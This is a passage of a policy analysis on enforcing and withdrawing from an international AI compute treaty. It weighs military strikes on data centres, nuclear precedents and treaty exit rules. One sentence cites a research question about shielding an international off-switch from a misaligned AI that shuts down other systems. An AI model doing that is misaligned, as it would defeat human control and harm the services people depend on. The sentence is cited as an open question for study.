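The Security Council could authorise force, and the United States and China hold two of its five vetoes. In 2011 it authorised force in Libya 19 days after first imposing sanctions, with Russia and China abstaining. In that time, about 620 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while a run of 10²⁷ would need about 620,000. A high ceiling on training compute would therefore often leave time for a lawful decision on force, at least against a small state without a protector on the Council.

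### What earlier attacks achieved

No state has openly attacked another's AI project to stop it. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues cite several of these attacks in support of Article XII.

| Attack | Immediate result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Reactor destroyed | Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme |
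| Israeli bombing of a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Reactor destroyed | No known attempt to rebuild it |
| Stuxnet computer worm against Iran, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges damaged | Iran replaced them and kept expanding |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Main enrichment sites badly damaged | Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium |

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack was counterproductive. The reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made misuse difficult. After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended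 that programme. Supporters of the raid answer that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, though Braut-Hegghammer's findings suggest that it might not have had one even without the raid.

The Security Council also condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The vote was unanimous, with the United States in favour, but the Council imposed no sanctions.

Syria was less able to recover. According to American officials, North Korea had helped build its reactor, and Syria lacked the expertise and industry to replace it easily. A small non-party that depended on imported chips would be in a similar position, especially if a supply ban stopped it from buying more. A state that made its own chips would be more like Iraq or Iran, because it would have the people and factories to start again somewhere harder to find.

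Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly created together, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant until they broke. Abecassis estimates that it affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. He thinks destroying hardware across an AI cluster this way would be harder, because the machines can differ in type and operator, and staff can switch them off once they notice an attack. However, cyber sabotage avoids some of the political consequences of bombing, and Iran did not start a war over Stuxnet.

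In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs designed to destroy deeply buried targets. According to a leaked early American assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after the strikes, and in November the agency still could not verify where the uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026.

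A trained model would be even easier to save from a strike than uranium, because its owner can copy it anywhere. Parties would therefore need to strike before the training run ended and then keep watching for an attempt to restart it.

### Data centres as military targets

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's Emirati data centres in March 2026 showed how easy such sites are to damage. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. An attacker can stop a cluster by destroying its cooling equipment or substation, even if the chips are undamaged. A large replacement transformer can take two years or more to arrive.

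These attacks reveal less about how to destroy a training cluster. Amazon's sites served ordinary cloud customers, and no public account shows how many AI chips were lost, if any. If a training cluster's chips survived an attack, the owner could move them to another building with enough power. Such a building would be easy to find, because the 390 H100s that can exceed the MIRI ceiling in a month need less than 300 kilowatts for the chips themselves.

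A strike would also affect civilians. Banks and payment companies that relied on the Amazon sites reported outages. Article XII directs parties to limit harm to essential services, but a cluster that trains a forbidden model might also serve hospitals.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres for frontier AI are too large and produce too much heat to put underground easily. Emirati officials have considered it anyway, and a government that expected a protective action would have a stronger reason to pay for underground construction.

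### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

Even if the United States and China both joined an agreement, any of the seven other nuclear-armed states (Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) could stay outside it. If China stayed out, the most capable holdout would also have hundreds of warheads and a veto in the Security Council.

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. President Lyndon Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. No American president has accepted the risk of attacking the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

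Nuclear weapons do not prevent every conventional attack. In May 2025, India bombed Pakistani air bases during a four-day conflict, and in June Ukraine used drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers. Neither attack led to a nuclear response. In both cases, however, the countries were already fighting, whereas parties attacking a cluster would have to start a conflict with a state that might regard its AI programme as vital to its security.

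Cyberattacks carry some of the same risk. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Other nuclear powers could adopt the same policy for their AI clusters. Weaker nuclear powers might also become more aggressive as they fell behind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state such as Russia could prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

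Delaney points out that the preferred policy depends on how bad one thinks nuclear war would be compared with uncontrolled AI development. Scher and colleagues would accept serious risks because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. A government that thought the danger small or distant would have no reason to risk nuclear war over a cluster. Article XII is therefore least credible against nuclear-armed holdouts, which include most of the states that could best afford a large cluster.

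Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. India and Pakistan have a comparable agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. Parties could offer a nuclear-armed non-party the same terms for any clusters it declared, which would reveal some of its capacity without inspections. The promise would also protect any forbidden work at those sites, so it makes more sense under a limit meant to slow a race than under one meant to prevent a single dangerous system.

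### Mistaken strikes and pretexts

Even a good detection method could produce mostly false alarms if forbidden runs were rare. Suppose non-parties have 100 large clusters, of which two are training forbidden models. A method that detects 90 percent of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other clusters would produce, on average:

correct alarms = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alarms = 98 × 0.05 = 4.9

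About 73 percent of the alarms would be wrong. To reduce that share to 10 percent, the method would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless cluster in 500. The numbers are invented, but this example shows why a single source of evidence, such as power use, should not be enough to justify an attack.

The United States probably misjudged a target in 1998, when it fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, claiming that a soil sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and outside experts found the evidence of weapons work weak. In 1999 the United States released the owner's frozen assets instead of defending its claims in court. The purpose of a data centre is even harder to judge from outside.

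Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Desert Fox as a precedent. In this four-day campaign in 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors left before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. The United States and Britain justified their 2003 invasion by claiming that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, and the inspectors' absence had made this claim harder to disprove. Investigators found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion.

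Article XII forbids using AI as a pretext for regime change or territorial gain, but a party could still benefit from an attack within those limits. Destroying a commercial rival's data centre would help the attacker's companies, and the draft's presumption about training above the ceiling would make the attack easy to justify. Other governments could check the required public statement, but only after the strike.

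Parties could demand that the attacker publish its evidence before acting. In 1962 the United States showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which convinced many governments. Its 2003 presentation on Iraq's weapons was wrong on the main points. Publishing evidence would also warn the cluster's owner, who could finish a small training run or copy the model before anyone acted.

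## What happens when a party withdraws

A state that leaves an agreement is usually more capable than one that never joined. As a member, it could buy AI chips and chip-making machines that parties refused to sell to non-parties, and it may still have them when it leaves. Its researchers know which training methods the agreement's technical body approved, and its officials have watched inspections and may have learned what inspectors miss.

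A withdrawing state's past membership also leaves the other parties better informed, because they have its last register of chip locations and serial numbers. But the register goes out of date once inspectors leave and the owner can move the chips. The MIRI draft requires members to gather their chips in a limited number of declared sites, partly because, as Scher and colleagues explain, such sites are easier to watch and disable. This also means that a state that withdraws has large clusters ready for training.

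### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft agreement has no end date. Under Article XV, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have endangered its supreme interests. The phrase is common in arms control treaties, including the NPT, and the state alone judges whether it applies. Unlike the NPT, the draft does not require the state to name the events. A government could cite a rival's hidden cluster, damage to its own economy, or sudden progress by a state outside the agreement.

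A withdrawing party must give the technical body 12 months' notice and remains bound by the agreement during that year. It must cooperate while inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. Under their supervision, it must either send its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to a place the Executive Council approves or have them permanently disabled. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond those they could readily find in earlier treaties.

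This makes leaving very expensive. One million H100s cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, and Article XV does not mention compensation. If a government wanted to train a forbidden model, following the procedure would mean losing the hardware it needed. It would do better to stay in until it was ready to break the agreement, or to give notice and then keep the chips. The procedure suits a government that dislikes the inspections or the council but has no plans for advanced AI, and such a government is unlikely to have a million chips.

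Inspectors would also struggle to certify what Article XV requires. They could confirm that the large clusters were gone. But the state could keep sets of chips too small to count as clusters, its researchers would keep their knowledge, and someone could hide a trained model on a hard drive and run it later on smuggled chips.

After the 12-month notice period, the state is a non-party and remains exposed to protective actions under Article XV. Scher and colleagues present cooperation during the notice period as a way to avoid these actions. This gives a small state a strong reason to hand over its chips, though a nuclear-armed state would have much less to fear.

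### Withdrawal clauses in other drafts

Other proposals make leaving easier. The last column of the table shows how many runs of 10²⁷ FLOP a cluster of one million H100s could complete during the notice period if nobody stopped it.

| Proposal | Notice | Must the leaver give reasons? | Must it give up chips? | Runs of 10²⁷ FLOP during notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 12 months | No | Yes | 31 |
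| Miotti's treaty | 6 months | Yes | No | 15 |
| Finke's recommendation | 4 months | Not specified | No | 10 |

The version of the MIRI draft published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same 12-month period. Under Article XV of that version, a new International Superintelligence Agency certifies that the withdrawing party can no longer build dangerous AI.

Miotti's treaty uses the same "extraordinary events" test but requires the withdrawing state to describe the events in its notice. It has no rule on that state's hardware. A state could join, buy chips as a member in good standing, and leave with all of them six months after giving notice.

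The shortest notice period in the table comes from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which assumes that China and NATO members have signed but some weaker AI powers have not. Finke imagines that one of these outsiders acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Companies have completed a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so a party that wanted to stay ahead of the outsider would need its withdrawal to take effect within that time.

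Finke wants short notice so that a party can respond to a holdout, while Scher and the other MIRI drafters want longer notice so that there is time to disarm the party that is leaving. Four months would be very little time to remove a large state's chips. But in a crisis like the one Finke describes, a party bound for another 12 months might break the agreement.

Parties could also leave out a withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state then has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The UN Charter, for example, has no withdrawal clause. Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the United Nations but returned the following year. Finke would prefer to omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. But a government that is unsure about the dangers of AI may refuse to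 sign an agreement it has no right to leave.

Even without a withdrawal clause, a state could invoke Article 62 of the Convention, which allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the parties is a likely example. That argument would be weak under the MIRI draft, because Article 62 generally covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and several of the draft's articles are about holdouts.

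Finke also recommends that the agreement end after five years unless the parties accept conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two years. If they did neither, every party would be free of it at the same time. Finke warns that developers who expected this could spend the final months preparing to expand. They might stockpile chips and design large training runs to start the day it ended.

### How much protection 12 months' notice gives

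One million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days, using the formula given earlier. A state that expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice could finish such a run more than 11 months before its withdrawal took effect. The run would violate the agreement, but the state would still have a working model. The notice period therefore protects the other parties only if the chips are under outside control or out of use for most of the year.

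Article XV sets no timetable for removing the chips. If a state with one million H100s gave them up at a steady pace over the 12 months, it would give up about 2,700 a day. The table shows what the state could still do if it stopped partway and kept the rest.

| Months since notice | H100s left | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 6 | 500,000 | 23 days |
| 9 | 250,000 | 47 days |
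| 11 | 83,000 | nearly 5 months |

If the other parties needed three months to stop a prohibited run, they would be safe only once fewer than 130,000 chips were left, which would take more than ten of the 12 months. Under the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, that threshold would be 130 chips, so they would be exposed until almost the last day.

A better rule would put the chips out of use as soon as a state gave notice and remove them later. Scher and Thiergart describe a crude way to shut the chips down by disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup power. Inspectors could confirm that it stayed off by measuring its power draw and perhaps by taking thermal images. If a building also houses ordinary computers, the operator could unplug only the AI chips, with cameras monitoring them.

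A state that changed its mind could reconnect the power within days, so inspectors might also remove the cables and switches that let the chips train a model together. The withdrawing state would then lose all its AI services almost a year before it was free of the agreement. A government would probably accept that only if it expected something worse, such as a military strike.

### Limits on production and equipment

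The fewer chips a state has when it gives notice of withdrawal, the fewer the other parties have to remove. This is one reason Article VI of the MIRI draft allows a cap on yearly chip production.

Suppose a party has 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 59 days. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's has recently, it would have about 3.1 million after three years and could complete the same run in less than four days. If the council allowed only enough production to replace old chips, the run would still take 59 days.

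States with few chips would have the most reason to refuse a cap that allowed only replacement chips, because such a cap would preserve the American lead. The draft limits total production without dividing it between countries. Any division that favoured poorer members would take chips from companies in the United States and China, and both governments would have to approve it.

The rule that the United States and China must agree on every transfer of chip-making equipment has a similar purpose. The two countries are supposed to consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw, so a state they suspect would receive fewer of the benefits of membership. That could make it more likely to leave. Its government might also refuse to let two foreign powers judge its loyalty before its companies could build a factory.

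### Off-switches and shared licences

Scher and colleagues suggest three stronger measures that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several parties to keep working. Or states could place important clusters in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner's government withdrew.

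The remote deactivation in Article VII is a weaker form of the off-switch. The Executive Council would control it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block the deactivation of their own chips.

Mutual off-switches would let each country shut down the other's data centres without its consent, which is also the best reason to refuse them. A government could threaten to use its switch in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. If a war seemed close, each side would have a reason to use its switch first. A hacker who broke into the system could shut down hospitals, banks and military computers that depended on AI.

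*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves several of these problems open. Its research questions include which institution should run an international off-switch, how engineers could protect it against human hackers and against a misaligned AI that shut down other systems, and how far AI could spread before an off-switch became infeasible.

China has already objected to the possibility of a foreign off-switch. In July 2025, after members of the US Congress had proposed location checks for exported chips, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips do not have off-switches and should not have them. That dispute concerned switches that only the United States would control. China might object less to an arrangement that gave it the same power over American chips, but the United States would then have to accept Chinese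 switches in clusters that serve its own armed forces.

Licences issued jointly by several states would reduce the danger of blackmail, but allies could keep a withdrawing state's chips running. Suppose five states issue licences and a chip needs approval from any three. If the withdrawing state is one of the five, it needs only two allies among the others to keep its chips working. If its own approval does not count, it needs three of the other four, so two opponents can shut its chips down. A state that expects to have more opponents than friends would be unwise to accept these terms.

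Like the usage allowances described earlier, these licences would have to expire quickly. Licences for one million H100s would have to expire within 12 days to keep the chips below 10²⁷ FLOP, or within 17 minutes to keep them below 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart write that manufacturers would probably have to harden the chips during production, and that it may be difficult to design mechanisms that withstand a determined adversary. A state with its own chip factories could also make some chips without the mechanism, unless foreign inspectors watched every production line.

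*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could shut down automatically when a cluster exceeds a set threshold. If the shutdown were fully automatic, no foreign official could use it as a threat, and it would work the same way before and after a withdrawal. The paper acknowledges that not all of its mechanisms are ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes.

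Clusters in third countries need no new technology, but it is difficult to find a host that both the United States and China trust. The host could also seize the chips for itself. No major power would put its most sensitive military computing on foreign soil.

### North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It joined in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it nuclear power reactors, but did not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begin full inspections until 1992. Samples from its Yongbyon site suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites.

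North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, blaming American military exercises with South Korea and what it called the agency's bias. Article X of the treaty requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and American diplomats met its representatives in New York. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it.

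In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making weapons. About 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium stayed in North Korea under International Atomic Energy Agency seals.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that all but one day of its notice period had already passed in 1993.

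Other governments objected that North Korea could not revive a suspended notice ten years later and had to give another three months' notice. Some also argued that a state cannot escape the consequences of earlier violations by withdrawing. The parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. At their meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on a table. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States is among the states that consider North Korea in violation of the treaty.

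The Security Council took no action against the withdrawal in 2003. North Korea extracted the plutonium from the fuel rods, enough for several bombs, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions only after that test. It also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and ordered it to meet the obligations of a party to the NPT.

The fuel rods are the closest parallel to a withdrawing state's chips. The agency could use seals to confirm that nobody was using the rods, but the seals could not stop a government that was willing to break them openly. If the rods had left the country in the 1990s, North Korea would have had much less plutonium when it withdrew. This supports the requirement in Article XV for removal or destruction. Other states also had far more time to respond in the nuclear case than they would with chips, since almost four years passed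 between the breaking of the seals and the first test.

### Proposals to make leaving the NPT harder

North Korea's exit led to several proposals for handling the next withdrawal. The UN panel that rejected preventive force in 2004 recommended that any notice of withdrawal prompt an immediate check of the state's compliance, if necessary on the Security Council's orders. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, wanted the Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance so that it would not have to negotiate a response during a crisis. Many developing states resisted new conditions on withdrawal, which they saw as an attempt to rewrite their right under Article X.

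The Council took some of these steps in September 2009, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to reserve the right to demand the return of their nuclear material and equipment, and of any plutonium or enriched uranium made with them, if the buyer withdrew from its inspection agreement or the IAEA found it in violation.

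These provisions on exports are recommendations, so they protect suppliers only if they appear in the contract or treaty governing each sale. A supplier's right to take back what it sold also depends on the withdrawing state's cooperation. If North Korea had bought its reactor under such terms, the supplier could have demanded it back in 2003, but nobody could have collected it without North Korea's permission.

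Resolution 1887 also urged exporters to make sure that inspections of supplied goods continue after a buyer ends its general inspection agreement. This is needed because most NPT members accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material only while they belong to the treaty. Older IAEA agreements, such as those with India and Pakistan, cover a particular reactor or shipment of fuel, and inspections continue whether or not the state belongs to the NPT.

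Parties to an AI agreement could attach inspections to individual chips in the same way. Whoever owned a chip above a certain speed would have to declare its location and admit inspectors for the chip's whole working life. Following the example of Resolution 1887, parties could extend this duty to chips that a factory made with imported machines. A state that left the agreement would then still have to allow inspections of nearly everything it had bought as a member.

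Inspections tied to particular goods do not cover what a state makes entirely by itself. North Korea built the reactor that produced its plutonium at home. China could similarly leave an AI agreement while holding chips of its own design that no foreign contract covered. Article XV avoids this gap by covering every cluster on the withdrawing state's territory, whatever its origin.

### Obligations that survive withdrawal

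Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, but withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the treaty created while the state was a party. The treaty can provide otherwise.

Under the MIRI draft, a state that completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the third month of its notice period would still be responsible for the violation after it left. If it waited until the day after it left, the run would not violate the agreement. It is harder to say whether a state that had kept its chips in violation of Article XV would still have to hand them over after leaving. The other parties could argue that the duty arose during the notice period and therefore survives, while the departing state could reply that withdrawal released it from a duty it had not yet performed.

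The drafters could prevent this dispute by stating in one sentence that a withdrawing state's removal duties continue until it has fulfilled them. They could also delay the withdrawal's legal effect until the technical body has certified the removal. A state that kept its chips would then legally remain a party, and the other parties could treat its next large training run as a violation.

Treaty rules that restrict withdrawal have a poor record when a government feels threatened. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is fighting a war. In 2025 Ukraine, then at war with Russia, announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

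### Would other parties follow?

Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. In the tipping-point example from the discussion of trade penalties, a state joined once members controlled more than half of the trade it needed. If members control 55 percent of that trade and one with 10 percent leaves, the remaining share falls to 45 percent, and the state that joined has a reason to leave too.

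The record of earlier treaties is mixed.

| Exit | What other parties did |
|---|---|
| Japan ends the Washington Naval Treaty, notice in 1934 | The treaty expired for all parties in 1936, and the main naval powers began building new battleships |
| United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002 | Russia abandoned START II, a separate nuclear arms treaty, the next day |
| North Korea announces its exit from the NPT, 2003 | No party has followed |
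| United States leaves the Paris climate agreement, 2020 and 2026 | No party has followed |
| Five European states give notice under the mine treaty, 2025 | The notices came within about two months of each other |

Exits seem to spread when they leave the remaining parties less safe, or when several states face the same threat. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty because of what Russia, which borders all five and never joined, might do. Their situation resembles Finke's example of a holdout that catches up. Japan and South Korea had good reason to fear North Korea's weapons, but both relied on American protection and stayed in the NPT.

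These cases suggest that an AI agreement would be at high risk if a state that withdrew kept its chips, though they are too few to establish a rule. The state's neighbours might think they had to race as well, because no ally could protect them against a rival's superintelligence in the way that American forces protect South Korea. They would have much less reason to race if the state's clusters were verifiably gone.

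The Washington treaty let any party end it with two years' notice, and Japan did so. Finke would omit a withdrawal clause in some circumstances, partly because the treaty was relatively successful, but that success is better evidence that a limit can last for over a decade with such a clause.

### If the United States or China leaves

Article XV would be hardest to apply to the two states that run the agreement. The MIRI draft does not suspend a withdrawing party's seat on the Executive Council during the 12 months after it gives notice. The United States could give notice and then veto every proposed destination for its chips, every challenge inspection and any call for sanctions against it. It would also keep receiving everything the technical body learned about other parties' clusters.

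China could still act alone. The draft gives each council member a role in certifying that a withdrawing party can no longer build dangerous AI, and a party can take protective action without the council's approval. But neither power helps against a nuclear-armed state that refuses to cooperate.

The agreement would also work badly after an American withdrawal. China would be the only member of the council, so it could amend the text by itself. The technical body would lose an important source of money, because council members pay its regular budget. Training runs above 10²² FLOP need an American inspector's approval, so no party could lawfully start one until China changed the rule. Few American allies would stay in an agreement that China governed alone.

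The earlier version of the draft would handle such an exit better. Under Article III of *If Anyone Builds It*, a conference of all parties elects the council's members and sets overall policy, so the remaining states could fill an empty seat. The draft could also adopt the European Union's rule that a departing member takes no part in the other leaders' discussions or decisions about its exit. The United States and China might each resist losing its own vote, but each would probably want the rule to apply to the other.

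The United States could withdraw soon after an election. Presidents have left arms control treaties without asking the Senate, and the country has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. Under Article XV, a president who wanted to leave would first have to remove or disable AI chips equivalent to about 14 million H100s, based on American holdings at the end of 2025. Those chips would cost about $450 billion at 2025 prices. It is very unlikely that any president would do this, or that a Chinese leader would do the equivalent.

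The main deterrent to withdrawal by the United States or China is that the other would resume training too. This works only while both governments think a race would leave them worse off. If China left, the United States could try to hold the remaining parties together while it decided whether to resume training itself. If the United States left, the agreement would no longer cover most of the world's compute, and the remaining parties could do little to limit AI training.
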